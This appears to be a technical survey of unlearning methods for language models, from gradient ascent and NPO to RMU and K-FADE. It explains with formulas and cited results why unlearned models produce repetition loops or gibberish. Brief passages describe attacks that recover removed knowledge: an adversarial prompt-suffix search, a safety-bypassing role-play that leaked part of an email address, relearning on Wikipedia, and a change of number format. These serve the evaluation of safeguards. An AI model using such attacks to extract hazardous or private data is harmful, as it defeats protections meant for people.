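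Gradient ascent failed the second requirement. On a TOFU task with Llama 2, its G-effect on the forget set fell to about −350,000, and its G-effect on other data followed almost the same curve. The largest effects were in the network's early layers, which Wang and colleagues associate with general knowledge. The harm accumulates over the steps, so near-zero values late in the run did not indicate recovery. NPO's effects were much smaller on both the forget set and other data. But every objective Wang and colleagues tested still harmed other data unless they added a loss to protect it.

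They trace the extreme values to a factor in the gradient of a log-probability:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_t = \frac{1}{p_t}\,\nabla_\theta p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the forget answer's token at position $t$. The factor $1/p_t$ grows without limit as the model forgets the token. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) counters it by multiplying each token's log-probability by $p_t^{\alpha}$. If training treats this weight as a constant when computing the gradient, $\alpha = 1$ cancels the factor exactly. The method then lowers the probability itself, which cannot go below zero, instead of its logarithm. Wang and colleagues describe the weight as a form of early stopping, applied to each token separately.

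WGA with a KL term to protect other data kept Llama 2's utility at 0.64 after unlearning 5% of the authors, compared with 0.63 for the original model, 0.53 for NPO and zero for gradient ascent. Applying NPO's weight to tokens instead of whole answers also raised its utility to 0.63. Both token-wise methods left less extractable knowledge of the forget set than ordinary NPO, but NPO had higher forget quality. This difference matters for fluency because a model can move further from normal writing when unlearning removes more knowledge than retraining would.

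Researchers disagree about why NPO's weight works. Wang and colleagues concluded that it favours examples whose removal does little harm elsewhere. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked on the earlier paper, dispute this in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*. They hand-labelled the tokens in TOFU answers that carry the facts, then compared importance weighting, which favours those tokens, with saturation weighting, which favours tokens the model has not yet forgotten. NPO and SimNPO behaved like saturation weighting. On this account, NPO slows the forgetting of an answer as its probability falls, without singling out the tokens that carry the facts.

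Saturation weighting gave the better balance overall, and combining the two kinds helped further. The labelled tokens tended to have low probability, so Yang and colleagues replaced the hand labels with a formula, which they call SatImp:

$$w_t = p_t^{\beta_1}\,(1 - p_t)^{\beta_2}$$

With their TOFU settings, $\beta_1 = 5$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, the weight peaks at a probability of 0.83. At 0.1 it is more than 7,000 times smaller than at the peak, so a token the model has mostly forgotten is pushed down almost no further. Tokens the model predicts with near certainty, including many that serve only grammar, also get little weight at first.

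SatImp kept Llama 2 at a utility of 0.62 on the TOFU task of forgetting 5% of the fictitious authors. On WMDP, it lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 64.6% to 24.7%, about the level of guessing among four options. Yang and colleagues call this result exceptional, but accuracy on the general exam MMLU also fell close to guessing, from 58.5% to 32.0%. They describe these runs as using "forget-only regularization", so a retain set might have limited the damage. A weighting formula that works well on TOFU's 200 fictitious authors evidently does not guarantee a usable model when the forget set is a field of science.

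### No replacement for the old answer

All the losses described so far depend on the forget answer's own probabilities. In the three-token example, NPO left "Kuwait" with a probability of 0.028 and moved nearly all the rest to "Cairo". The loss would have been the same if that probability had gone to "purple". "Cairo" gained it because it was already the runner-up and the example adjusted the logits directly. In a real network, where the same weights produce all the text, a rare token or a fragment can gain probability as easily as a sensible alternative.

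Gu and colleagues saw this failure in a publicly released NPO model. Like the GradDiff model, it favoured a few irrelevant tokens, answered only 53 general-knowledge questions correctly and could no longer follow instructions. They attribute the damage partly to unbounded growth that NPO inherits from gradient ascent, but this is inconsistent with the formula, in which NPO's loss approaches zero as the answer's probability falls. Their point about unrelated tokens fits better, because raising those tokens' scores also lowers the ratio $r$. The floor limits how much the loss can fall with further forgetting, but not how much other text the early, nearly unweighted steps can damage.

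Yang and colleagues got almost the opposite result from NPO on WMDP. Their model still scored 56.1% on MMLU, but it also answered 52.6% of the biology questions correctly. NPO can therefore remove too little knowledge or ruin the model, depending on how long and how hard the developer trains.

### Aiming for a flat distribution

Primal-dual unlearning (PDU) does specify what should replace the old answer. Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, average the following quantity over the tokens of the forget answers and minimise it:

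$$\left(\max_k z_k - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{k=1}^{V} z_k\right)^2$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$ and $V$ is the vocabulary size. The quantity is zero only when all logits are equal, so the target is the uniform distribution. For Llama 2, this distribution gives each of the 32,000 tokens a probability of about 0.003%.

PDU protects other knowledge by limiting the retain loss instead of giving it a fixed weight. The developer chooses how far the retain loss may rise above its original value. After a warm-up period, the algorithm raises the retain weight whenever the loss exceeds this limit and lowers it when the loss is below the limit, so that forgetting can proceed without interference.

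In tests that removed 10% of the TOFU authors from Llama 3.1, PDU had the highest utility of the methods tested, at 0.73. But a language model acting as judge rated its fluency at only 7.7 out of 10, against 9.8 for the retrained model and 9.4 for NPO. Entesari and colleagues call the lower fluency an artifact of successful unlearning and say that writing on other tasks was unaffected. They also suggest that the push towards uniformity may be responsible. This second explanation is more convincing, because the retrained model also lacks the deleted knowledge and still writes fluently.

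The output of a PDU model may not look like random words. When Peleg and colleagues asked one about a singer's 2007 crisis, it listed other celebrities and then repeated "2007". An NPO model answered the same question with a short, readable account of a false scandal. The PDU model probably looped because PDU flattens predictions only along the original forget answer. Once the model writes a different first word, it is continuing text that the forget loss never trained it on.

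## How representation misdirection produces nonsense

Primal-dual unlearning sets a target for the model's output, while representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) sets one in the middle of the network. A language model is a stack of layers, and Zephyr, the 7-billion-parameter model used in most of the experiments below, has 32. For each token, every layer takes in a long vector of numbers, adds something to it and passes the result on. These vectors are the model's activations, and the running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. RMU trains the model to scramble the activations partway up the stack when the text belongs to the forget set.

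### The two-term loss

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with a test of hazardous knowledge. Their first version, CUT, was meant to make the model resemble a beginner. They prompted the original model with "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at", followed by a topic such as bioterrorism, and subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones to get the direction in which to push the model's activations. In April 2024 they replaced CUT with RMU, which pushes in a random direction instead. RMU is simpler and performed about as well, according to the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms.

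Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, use the following procedure for Zephyr:

1. Choose a layer $\ell$, here layer 7.
2. Draw a vector whose entries are random numbers between 0 and 1, scale it to length 1, and keep this vector $u$ for the whole run.
3. Pass forget text through the model and measure how far its activations at layer $\ell$ are from $c\,u$, where $c$ is a fixed number, here 6.5.
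4. Pass ordinary text, taken from Wikipedia, through both the model and a frozen copy of the original, and measure how far apart their activations are at layer $\ell$.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce both distances, and repeat steps 3 to 5 for 500 updates.

The loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}\left\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_R}\left\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\mathrm{orig}}(x)\right\|^2$$

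where $h$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and $\alpha$ is the retain weight. Training changes weights only in layer $\ell$ and the two layers below it. All the layers above keep their original weights.

RMU's forget term cannot fall below zero, and its gradient with respect to an activation, $2(h - c\,u)$, shrinks as the activation nears the target $c\,u$. RMU therefore has a stopping point, which gradient ascent lacks, and the nonsense comes from activations near that target.

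Dang and colleagues set $\alpha$, the weight on the retain term, to 1,200. The weight needs to be large because the retain term starts at exactly zero and has to matter as soon as the retain activations drift. The target has length 6.5, so a forget activation that far from its target adds about 42, the square of 6.5, to the loss. With $\alpha$ at 1,200, a drift of 0.19 in the retain activations, 3% of the target's length, adds about as much.

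The direction $u$ has to stay the same throughout unlearning. According to *Beyond Forgetting*, drawing a new one at every update pushes the activations in unrelated directions, so they end up close to where they began.

Li and colleagues found that the method works better when the retain text differs clearly in subject from the forget text, because training on similar text can restore the knowledge. They measured general writing with MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by a language model. CUT lowered Zephyr's score only from 7.33 to 7.20, whereas the gradient-ascent method of Yao and colleagues lowered it to 1.00. But CUT also removed much of the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, the subjects nearest to the forget set.

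### How far to push

A larger $c$ lowers accuracy on hazardous questions faster, but Dang and colleagues found that it also lowers accuracy on MMLU, the general exam. The right value depends on the layer, because activations are longer in later layers. In layers 3 to 10 of Zephyr, activations on forget text were shorter than 6.5 at first, and training lengthened them towards the target. From layer 11 upwards, they were already longer than 6.5. Their lengths hardly changed during training, the forget loss did not converge, and the model kept its hazardous knowledge.

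Adaptive RMU, the remedy that Dang and colleagues propose, replaces the fixed number with a multiple of the activation's original length:

$$\text{target} = \beta\,\left\|h_{\mathrm{orig}}(x)\right\|\,u$$

They tried values of $\beta$ from 2 to 10 and report results for 5, so every forget activation has to point along $u$ and become five times its original length. This made unlearning work at most layers. At layer 7, where ordinary RMU already worked, it cut accuracy on the biology questions from 28.8% to 23.7% and lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.8 points. All of these scores come from multiple-choice questions, so they don't measure how well the model writes.

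### What the layers above receive

The LessWrong post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* compares the activations of an RMU model and the original model on hazardous text. They begin to differ significantly at the start of layer 8, where the loss acts, and the length of the RMU model's activations jumps there. The post describes the method as injecting a large "junk" vector into the residual stream in hazardous contexts and otherwise doing nothing. The layers above are unchanged, but their input is now unlike any they received in training, and they turn it into incoherent text.

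On this account, the knowledge is still in the model. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues tested this in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) by training an RMU version of Zephyr further on Wikipedia text, which contains none of the forget set's virology papers. Within 200 updates, accuracy on the hazardous biology questions returned to its original level, which could not have happened so quickly if RMU had erased the facts.

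Attacks that change only the prompt are less successful. Li and colleagues used an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a question so that the model answers it. The attack succeeded on the original Yi-34B, a larger open-weight model, in fewer than 50 steps. The CUT version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing, though they tried only one biology and one cybersecurity question. Dang and colleagues suggest why RMU resists this attack. The attack chooses its next change by calculating how each word of the prompt affects the answer. If the activations at layer $\ell$ are always close to $c\,u$, changing a word has almost no effect on later layers, so the calculation doesn't show which change would help.

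### The random-logit argument

Dang and colleagues also use this idea to explain the nonsense itself. They assume that a well-unlearned model moves the activation of every token in a forget text to

$$h = c\,u + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small random error, normally distributed with mean zero and variance $\eta$. Let $g$ stand for everything the layers above do and $W$ for the final matrix, so that the logits are $W g(h)$. Because $\varepsilon$ is small, a linear approximation gives

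$$\text{logits} \approx W g(c\,u) + W J \varepsilon$$

with $J$ the matrix of derivatives of $g$ at $c\,u$. The logits then follow a normal distribution with mean $W g(c\,u)$ and covariance $\eta\, W J J^{\top} W^{\top}$. The mean is the same for all forget text. Anything that distinguishes one question from another could survive only in $\varepsilon$, which the assumption treats as noise. Dang and colleagues conclude that the next-token scores become random, that confidence falls, and that wrong or nonsensical answers follow.

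To test this, they gave Zephyr 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions before and after RMU, had it generate 30 tokens per question by greedy decoding, and recorded the highest logit at every step. These maxima were widely spread before unlearning, but afterwards they clustered around a lower value in a roughly normal distribution, as the argument predicts. The test is indirect because adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a lower maximum does not prove a flatter distribution. The entropy of the next-token distribution would have measured confidence directly.

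The derivation explains why the answer no longer depends on the question, but it explains less well why the answer should look random. If $\varepsilon$ is small, the fixed part dominates, and the model should give nearly the same scores every time. Dang and colleagues suggest that a larger $c$ adds randomness because the variance of $c\,u$ grows with $c^2$. But $u$ is drawn only once, before training, so that variance describes differences between separately trained models, not variation from token to token in one model's output.

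A later paper from the same group, *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), connects random steering to gradient ascent. If $v$ is a small random vector with variance $\mu$ and $\ell(h)$ is the loss on the forget answer given activation $h$, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}_v\left[\ell(h+v)\right] \approx \ell(h) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(\nabla^2 \ell(h)\right)$$

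The last term is positive wherever the loss curves upwards, so noise in the activations raises the forget loss, as gradient ascent does. The approximation holds for small changes, but RMU moves activations much further, to a vector typically longer than the one it replaces, so the formula gives only the direction of the effect, not its size.

### One point for every prefix

Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, reach a sharper conclusion without assuming any noise. They call the text before a given token its prefix, and the activation that the model computes from it the prefix representation. For $m$ such representations $z_1, \dots, z_m$ with average $\bar z$, and leaving out a constant factor, RMU's forget term splits exactly into two parts:

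$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\|z_j - c\,u\|^2 = \|\bar z - c\,u\|^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\|z_j - \bar z\|^2$$

One part of the loss moves the average representation to the target $c\,u$. The other shrinks the differences between the representations, and it reaches zero only when they are all identical. Suppose the model should forget that a fictitious author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. If the representations of the prefixes about the father and the mother both reach $c\,u$, the layers above get the same input for each and must produce the same continuation, whether an occupation or nothing.

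If the activations collapsed completely, so that every position held the same vector, the layers above would only mix copies of that vector when they passed information between positions. The model would then give the same next-token scores at every step of its answer. But real prompts also contain words outside the forgotten subject, and the activations for those words stay closer to normal. This may be why RMU's output often varies instead of looping.

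Shkabrii and colleagues tested how the collapse affects facts a model should keep, using 1,024 fictitious people, each with one of eight occupations and one of eight university majors. They trained a small Llama 3.2 model on these facts, then had it forget the occupations of 256 people while keeping their majors. RMU reduced accuracy on the occupations to about the level of guessing, but accuracy on the majors also fell, from 99% to 19%, where guessing would give 12.5%. Trying other layers and settings did not solve this problem. Since both questions name the same person, pushing everything about that person to one point removes both answers.

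Their own method, PINT, trains the final-layer representations to carry no statistical information about the next token of the forget text, but lets them differ from one another. They prove that whenever RMU's forget loss is small, the statistical dependence between the representations and the next token is small too, so collapsing the representations is an extreme way to reach the same goal. PINT kept the majors at 97%.

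However, avoiding the collapse did not always preserve fluency. At a moderate strength on TOFU, PINT gave a plausible false answer to one question and began its answer to another with "au, su, reader, dis inquirin' 'bout themes". At a high strength, most of its answers were empty. Collapse is enough to cause nonsense but is not the only cause. Once a representation carries no information about which word comes next, the model may be unable to form a grammatical sentence.

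### Replacing the random vector with a meaningful one

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises methods of this kind for "unstructured, feature-agnostic perturbations" and calls for changing only selected features. Many researchers think that a model encodes concepts such as truth or positive sentiment as directions in its activation space. If so, pushing the activations of forget text along one of these directions should change the model's behaviour predictably, and *Beyond Forgetting* tests this.

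To find a direction, the experimenters took two contrasting sets of prompts, such as questions with true and with false answers, and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart by the original model's activations. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, gave the concept vector $\lambda$. The target for forget text was then

$$h_{\mathrm{orig}}(x) + c\,\lambda$$

and the retain term stayed as in RMU.

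Zephyr forgot the hazardous material about as well with a concept vector as with a random one, and its behaviour shifted in the chosen direction:

- With the truth vector, it answered 44.9% of questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, up from 39.0%. With a random vector it scored 38.4%.
- With a vector pointing from negative to positive sentiment, it labelled 44.9% of negative film-review sentences as positive, up from 13.3%. With a random vector the figure was 16.8%.

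Removing the truth direction from the activations, instead of adding it, lowered the score on misconceptions to 26.1%, so a meaningful vector has an effect that a random one does not.

*Beyond Forgetting* also proves that a random vector is unlikely to match a concept by accident. In Zephyr's 4,096 dimensions, the chance that the two have a cosine above 0.1 in absolute value is less than three in a billion. The proof assumes a vector drawn evenly from all directions, so it does not strictly cover RMU's vectors, which have only positive entries. Because of this restriction, two independent RMU vectors have a cosine of about 0.75.

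The film reviews and the misconceptions have nothing to do with weapons, so the push on forget text also changed behaviour on unrelated prompts. Similarly, Dang, Hoang and colleagues found that a single forget word in a harmless prompt can disturb the answer. Neither the film review test nor the misconceptions test measured whether answers to forget prompts became readable. They may not have, because CUT's target had the same form, the original activation plus a multiple of a meaningful vector, and CUT still produced gibberish under attack. Other researchers have tried vectors tied to a particular reply, such as a refusal, which at least gives the layers above an input they can already turn into a sentence.

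### The same ending by another route

K-FADE, the method of McKinney and colleagues, sets no target for the activations. It goes back to raising the loss on forget text, but chooses each change to the weights so that predictions on the retain set move as little as possible. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, the KL divergence on the retain set is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} G\,\delta$$

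where the matrix $G$, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, records how sensitive the retain predictions are to each weight and combination of weights. The best change within a fixed divergence budget points along

$$\delta \propto G^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L_F$$

with $L_F$ the loss to be raised. Imagine two weights that matter equally for the forget text, one of which affects the retain predictions a hundred times as strongly by this measure. If the two don't interact, the update moves the less sensitive weight a hundred times as far.

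For a model with 7 billion weights, $G$ would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. K-FADE approximates it with K-FAC, which treats each weight matrix separately and builds its part of $G$ from two much smaller matrices. McKinney and colleagues took only eight large steps on Zephyr, four for biology and four for cybersecurity, and re-estimated $G$ before each one.

K-FADE did well on benchmarks, cutting accuracy on the hazardous biology questions to 30.1%, about the same as RMU's 30.4%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%. McKinney and colleagues also ran both models on 30,000 everyday instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. The average per-token divergence from the original model was 0.029 for K-FADE and 0.053 for RMU. The researchers then looked at the instructions whose answers had changed most.

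| Method | Request | Start of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| K-FADE | Describe how a virus enters a host cell | "A virus (Ant Ant ) Ant Ant )" |
| K-FADE | Write a scientific statement about cells and a mutant peptide | "The Bl Ant Bas Re )" |
| RMU | Summarise a passage on the history and symptoms of smallpox | "Small Tcs near flo for pr in fl fl fl pr" |
| RMU | Summarise an article about the Ebola virus | "Can", then blank lines |

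These are the worst cases out of 30,000, but all four requests are harmless, and a school textbook covers how viruses enter cells. McKinney and colleagues say both methods cause damage only on a narrow set of prompts. RMU tended to fail when a prompt mentioned a specific disease, and K-FADE tended to fail when it concerned cell biology, virology or genetics. They attribute K-FADE's pattern to its more direct targeting of the virology papers in its forget set.

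K-FADE ends in nonsense because its constraint covers only the retain set, which for the biology steps was Wikipedia text. Multiplying by $G^{-1}$ steers the change into weights that barely affect this text, which is why the rest of the model survives. Nothing limits what happens to predictions on virology. The loss that K-FADE raises there is also harsher than the one in gradient ascent. For a correct token $y$ with logit $z_y$ it is

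$$-z_y + \log\sum_{i\neq y} e^{z_i}$$

Raising K-FADE's loss pushes $z_y$ down with a constant strength of 1, whereas gradient ascent pushes it down only weakly at first on memorised text. Neither loss favours a particular replacement, so "Ant" satisfies K-FADE's loss as well as a sensible word would.

A gentler run did better, but not on every question. To remove 5% of the fictional authors in TOFU from Llama 2, McKinney and colleagues took a single step with the ordinary prediction loss. When asked for the name of a geology author from Karachi, the model invented "Adeel Ahmed" in a normal sentence. When asked which genre the same author, Hina Ameen, writes in, it produced "Hina Shamoon Ame seldom, Hina Marve, Hina, Hina". The run still had a forget quality of 0.87, because that score compares the probabilities the model gives to prepared right and wrong answers and doesn't measure the text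 it writes. McKinney and colleagues list the loss of fluency on forgotten subjects as a limitation of their method.

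## Repetition loops and high-entropy gibberish

K-FADE's answer about viruses repeated the token "Ant" with stray brackets among the repeats. This output falls between a repetition loop and high-entropy gibberish, which is a string of varied, unconnected tokens. Both are useless to a reader, but a loop can occur when the model gives nearly all the probability to one next token, while high-entropy gibberish can occur when it spreads the probability almost evenly over many.

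### The two signatures in numbers

Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is stuck in a loop and gives the repeated token a probability of 0.95 at every step. Under the model itself, the perplexity of the loop is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp(-\log 0.95) = \frac{1}{0.95} \approx 1.05$$

however long the answer is. If the other 5% of the probability spreads evenly over the remaining tokens, the entropy of the distribution is 0.72, about the same as for a coin toss.

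If the model gives every token the same probability, 1/32,000, the entropy is at its maximum of 10.4 and the perplexity is 32,000. Both values are the same for any text, so such a model would score a clear sentence no better than a string of fragments.

Undamaged models fall between these values. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the original Llama 2's answers to forget prompts had an average perplexity of 8.6. After gradient ascent, the model answered one of these questions by writing "at" 128 times, with a perplexity of 1.22, which means it gave each "at" an average probability of about 0.82.

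### What the decoding rule does to each signature

The output text also depends on how the program picks tokens. The table shows the effect of three decoding rules. The last column uses Xu and colleagues' settings.

| Next-token distribution | Greedy decoding | Unrestricted sampling | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9, top-k 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at 0.95 at every step | Endless loop | Runs of about 20 repeats, broken by stray tokens | Endless loop |
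| Nearly uniform | Always the top-ranked token, so a loop if the ranking stays the same | A new random token at each step | A mix of at most five tokens if the ranking stays the same |

Xu and colleagues saw loops under sampling, but their settings left little randomness. Top-p 0.9 removes all alternatives to a token whose probability is at least 0.9, and a temperature of 0.7 raises a token to that level from about 0.83. With unrestricted sampling, a loop in which each token has probability 0.95 would have only a 0.14% chance of lasting 128 tokens.

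Restricted decoding can also hide a flat distribution. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.00004 and the others 0.00003, greedy decoding picks the most likely one. If that token remains the most likely at each step, the output is a loop, even though the model is almost as uncertain as it can be. Such a loop would have a perplexity of about 25,000 under the model.

In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 random weights, so that it had learned nothing, and asked it for book titles by a fictitious author. It wrote "depois", Portuguese for "afterwards", over and over. They describe such a model as guessing at random, with maximum entropy at every step. Unrestricted sampling from such a distribution would almost never give the same token twice in a row, so the loop probably came from greedy or heavily restricted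 decoding.

### How a suppressed model falls into a loop

Unlearning makes it easier to start the kind of self-reinforcing loop that Cardoso and colleagues describe. Under greedy decoding the sequence might run like this:

1. Unlearning has lowered the probability of the usual opening words, so no token is likely. The leader, say "at", has 3%.
2. Greedy decoding takes "at" anyway, as it would if the figure were 90%.
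3. The text now contains a word that doesn't belong there. The model has seen little text like it in training, and the parts of the network that copy earlier tokens have "at" to copy.
4. The probability of "at" climbs to 20%, then 60%, then 90%, and settles at 95%.
5. The end token never takes the lead, so the answer runs to its limit. Gradient ascent may have lowered the end token too, if the training answers included it.

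These probabilities are invented for illustration. A 128-token answer that followed them would have a perplexity of 1.10, because the uncertain first token hardly affects the average. A loop can therefore begin with a nearly flat distribution and still have low perplexity.

Unrestricted sampling would usually avoid this loop, since it would pick "at" only 3% of the time in step 1. It would more often pick another unsuitable token, and the answer might then become a series of unrelated fragments.

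A model can also repeat a whole sentence. When Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 with NPO and a KL term, it answered a question about a Jamaican novelist by repeating "The romance genre is not well-represented." Each sentence is grammatical, so a check for repeated single words would miss the repetition.

### The probability seesaw

Xu and colleagues attribute the broken text that suppression causes to a "probability seesaw effect". Probabilities have to add up to 1, so when training pushes one token's probability down, others rise. The result depends on how many good candidates the model had at the start.

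The table shows an invented example in which 1,000 other tokens share the remaining probability equally, and removing a token leaves the ratios among the others unchanged. The last column gives the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy.

| Model and stage | Top token | Runner-up | Each other token | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two candidates, before unlearning | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.0001 | 5 |
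| Two candidates, top token suppressed | 0 | 0.75 | 0.00025 | 10 |
| Two candidates, both suppressed | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| One candidate, before unlearning | 0.90 | none | 0.0001 | 3 |
| One candidate, top token suppressed | 0 | none | 0.001 | 1,000 |

When a model has two strong candidates for the next token, it first switches to its second choice and still writes normally. Xu and colleagues saw this in Llama 2, where the original model's second choice became the first choice after NPO. They warn that this second choice may also be sensitive. Gradient ascent went further and spread the probability over random tokens. Google's smaller Gemma 2, which they also tested, usually had one dominant candidate, so suppressing it led straight to a more uniform distribution.

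The seesaw doesn't fully explain why the model moves from its second choice to random tokens. Gradient ascent directly pushes down only the tokens in the forget answers. In the earlier three-token example, it drove "Kuwait" towards zero and left "Cairo" with nearly all the probability, however long it ran. "Cairo" would fall too only if it were the target in another forget answer or if changes to shared weights lowered its probability. Both are plausible in a real network, but Xu and colleagues inferred the sequence from charts of the five most likely tokens. Those charts can show that no token dominates, but not how the remaining probability is spread over the other tokens.

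The seesaw predicts that entropy eventually rises, but Gu and colleagues measured a sharp drop after gradient-ascent methods. They used different models and a different forget set, and the two groups may have stopped training at different points.

The seesaw also doesn't fully explain the contrast between Llama 2 and Gemma, where the choice of retain loss mattered at least as much as the shape of the original distribution. Gradient ascent with ordinary retain training gave forget answers an average perplexity below 2 in Llama 2 and above a billion in Gemma. This seems to fit the seesaw, but a billion is far more than uniform guessing over any vocabulary could produce. When Xu and colleagues replaced ordinary retain training with a KL term, Gemma's average fell to 1.53, as low as for a loop.

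### Where the repeated token first appears

Xu and colleagues also looked for where in the network the loop takes over. Researchers can convert any layer's activations into token scores to see which words score highest at that layer. Xu and colleagues did this in their 32-layer version of Llama 2, at the last position of a prompt asking for the mailing address of Carlos Rivera, an invented person.

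In the original model, the intermediate layers favoured general words such as "address" and "location", along with "Colomb", part of the answer. ReLearn, the method the paper proposes, trains a model to give vague replacement answers. The middle and later layers of the ReLearn model favoured "located", "address" and "Carlos", but not the answer. The NPO model also reached "address" before layer 20, but after that layer it favoured "at" all the way to the output. The gradient-ascent model also looped on "at".

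They then measured the KL divergence between each layer's prediction and the final one. It shrank gradually in the original and ReLearn models but changed abruptly in the other two. Xu and colleagues conclude that in those two models, the early layers still encode the meaning of the question, but the later layers no longer retrieve anything related to it and abruptly settle on a next token.

This reading covers one prompt and shows only where the symptom appears. The weights responsible could be in earlier layers, since a small change there can alter everything computed afterwards. The reading does suggest that the loop isn't just an accident of decoding, because "at" was the top-ranked word about a dozen layers before the program picked a token.

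A second analysis, by Xu and colleagues, may explain why whole groups of questions fail together. They traced which connections inside the network contributed most to an answer. At a strict threshold, some connections remained in the gradient-ascent and NPO models but none in the original and ReLearn models. The remaining connections were particularly those tied to the wording of the question, such as "How does ... background ...?" Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that gradient ascent and NPO make models forget question patterns as well as facts. This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that gradient ascent suppressed stock phrasing more than names.

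### Loops from gradient ascent, random tokens from misdirection?

Some evidence supports the first half of the simple rule that gradient ascent causes loops and representation misdirection causes random tokens. In the TOFU runs by Yuan and colleagues, models unlearned with gradient ascent answered the question about book titles with "Nak Nak Nak", whether the retain loss was the ordinary training loss or a KL term. Xu and colleagues got "at" on KnowUnDo and "$?" on TOFU.

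These loops repeat different kinds of tokens. Gu and colleagues saw rare tokens repeat, but "at" is one of the most common words in English. In KnowUnDo, a private address often follows "at", so the model may be stuck on the word just before the detail it should not give.

The rule for misdirection is weaker. Of the three RMU answers that McKinney and colleagues list as the most changed, only the one about smallpox contains varied fragments. The answers about the coronavirus and Ebola are almost all blank lines, which form a repetition loop when they continue to the end of an answer. One RMU model therefore produced both repetition loops and high-entropy gibberish on prompts about similar subjects.

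The theory behind RMU doesn't predict high entropy either. Dang and colleagues argue that misdirection turns the logits into normally distributed noise, but noise can give a flat or a sharply peaked distribution depending on its size. If the logits of $V$ tokens are independent draws with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, then $\sum_w e^{z_w} \approx V e^{s^2/2}$, the average logit weighted by probability is about $s^2$, and the entropy is

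$$H \approx \log V - \frac{s^2}{2}$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a standard deviation of $s = 1$ is equivalent to choosing among 19,400 equally likely tokens, and $s = 3$ to choosing among about 355. The approximation breaks down as $s$ approaches 4.6, where a handful of tokens have nearly all the probability.

Figures from McKinney and colleagues show that their RMU model's predictions were far from uniform on its worst prompts. Uniform guessing would give a KL divergence from the original model of at most 10.4 per token, but the three RMU answers had values between 18.4 and 19.6. The unlearned model therefore gave the words of the original answer thousands of times less probability than uniform guessing would. The figures don't show whether that probability went to a few wrong tokens or to many.

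Even a loss designed to produce a uniform distribution gives both forms. Yuan and colleagues proposed maximising the entropy of every prediction on the forget set, over the question as well as the answer, by minimising

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_t \,\|\, U) = \log V - H(P_t)$$

where $P_t$ is the model's distribution at position $t$ and $U$ is the uniform one. With ordinary retain training added, this method answered the question about book titles with one Cyrillic letter, repeated hundreds of times. On the same TOFU task, it answered a question about the occupations of an author's parents with a jumble of word pieces from several languages.

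After each of the second to fifth passes over the forget set, the jumble contained the word "occupations" from the question, or a fragment of that word. Random draws from 32,000 tokens would hardly ever produce either, so the jumble was not uniform noise.

Most of this evidence consists of single answers that researchers picked to illustrate a point, and McKinney and colleagues deliberately chose extreme ones. These examples are enough to refute a strict rule but not to estimate how often each method produces each form. A proper comparison would record the entropy at every step and decode the same unlearned model both greedily and with unrestricted sampling. Xu and colleagues used one decoding setting throughout.

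### Training length, the prompt and number formats

The amount of training affects whether a loop appears at all. In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) adjusted the learning rates of several methods so that the models stayed about equally useful. After this mild training, their gradient-ascent model still gave the forget answers an average probability of 83%. Asked for the title of an author's first book, it repeated the phrase "Hina Ameer's maiden book is" inside an otherwise readable answer. Average n-gram entropy, which measures how varied short word sequences are and is low for loops, was 4.67 on forget prompts for both this model and NPO.

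Yuan and colleagues found much more repetition when the forget set was larger, which means more updates in each pass. They scored answers about the remaining TOFU authors from 0 (one token repeated throughout) to 1 (no repeated tokens). Gradient ascent with a KL term scored 0.95 after removing 1% of the authors, 0.08 after 5% and 0 after 10%. Gradient ascent with ordinary retain training scored 0.95, 0.01 and 0.86, so repetition did not always increase with the size of the forget set. Yuan and colleagues observed that models trained with this second method can regain some usefulness once forgetting has levelled off.

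The form of the damage also changes with the prompt. When asked how fans could contact a fictitious person, Xu and colleagues' gradient-ascent model repeated "at" 128 times. When they put the same question inside a role-play designed to bypass safety training, the model wrote "at" mixed with part of an email address, including the person's correct name, so the loop had hidden some of the information without removing it.

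Storing the weights in a different format had a similar effect. Xu and colleagues compared two 16-bit formats, float16 and bfloat16. Bfloat16 records each number with fewer significant digits, so it can round away the small changes that unlearning makes. The researchers asked the models to complete the sentence "Sven Eriksson resides at".

| Model | Output in float16 | Output in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
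| Gradient ascent | "at", 128 times | "at 77 Frost Street, Stockholm." |
| NPO | "at 7 at 712 at Globus Stromberg at 71017 at Stockholm." | "77 Frost Street, Stockholm." |

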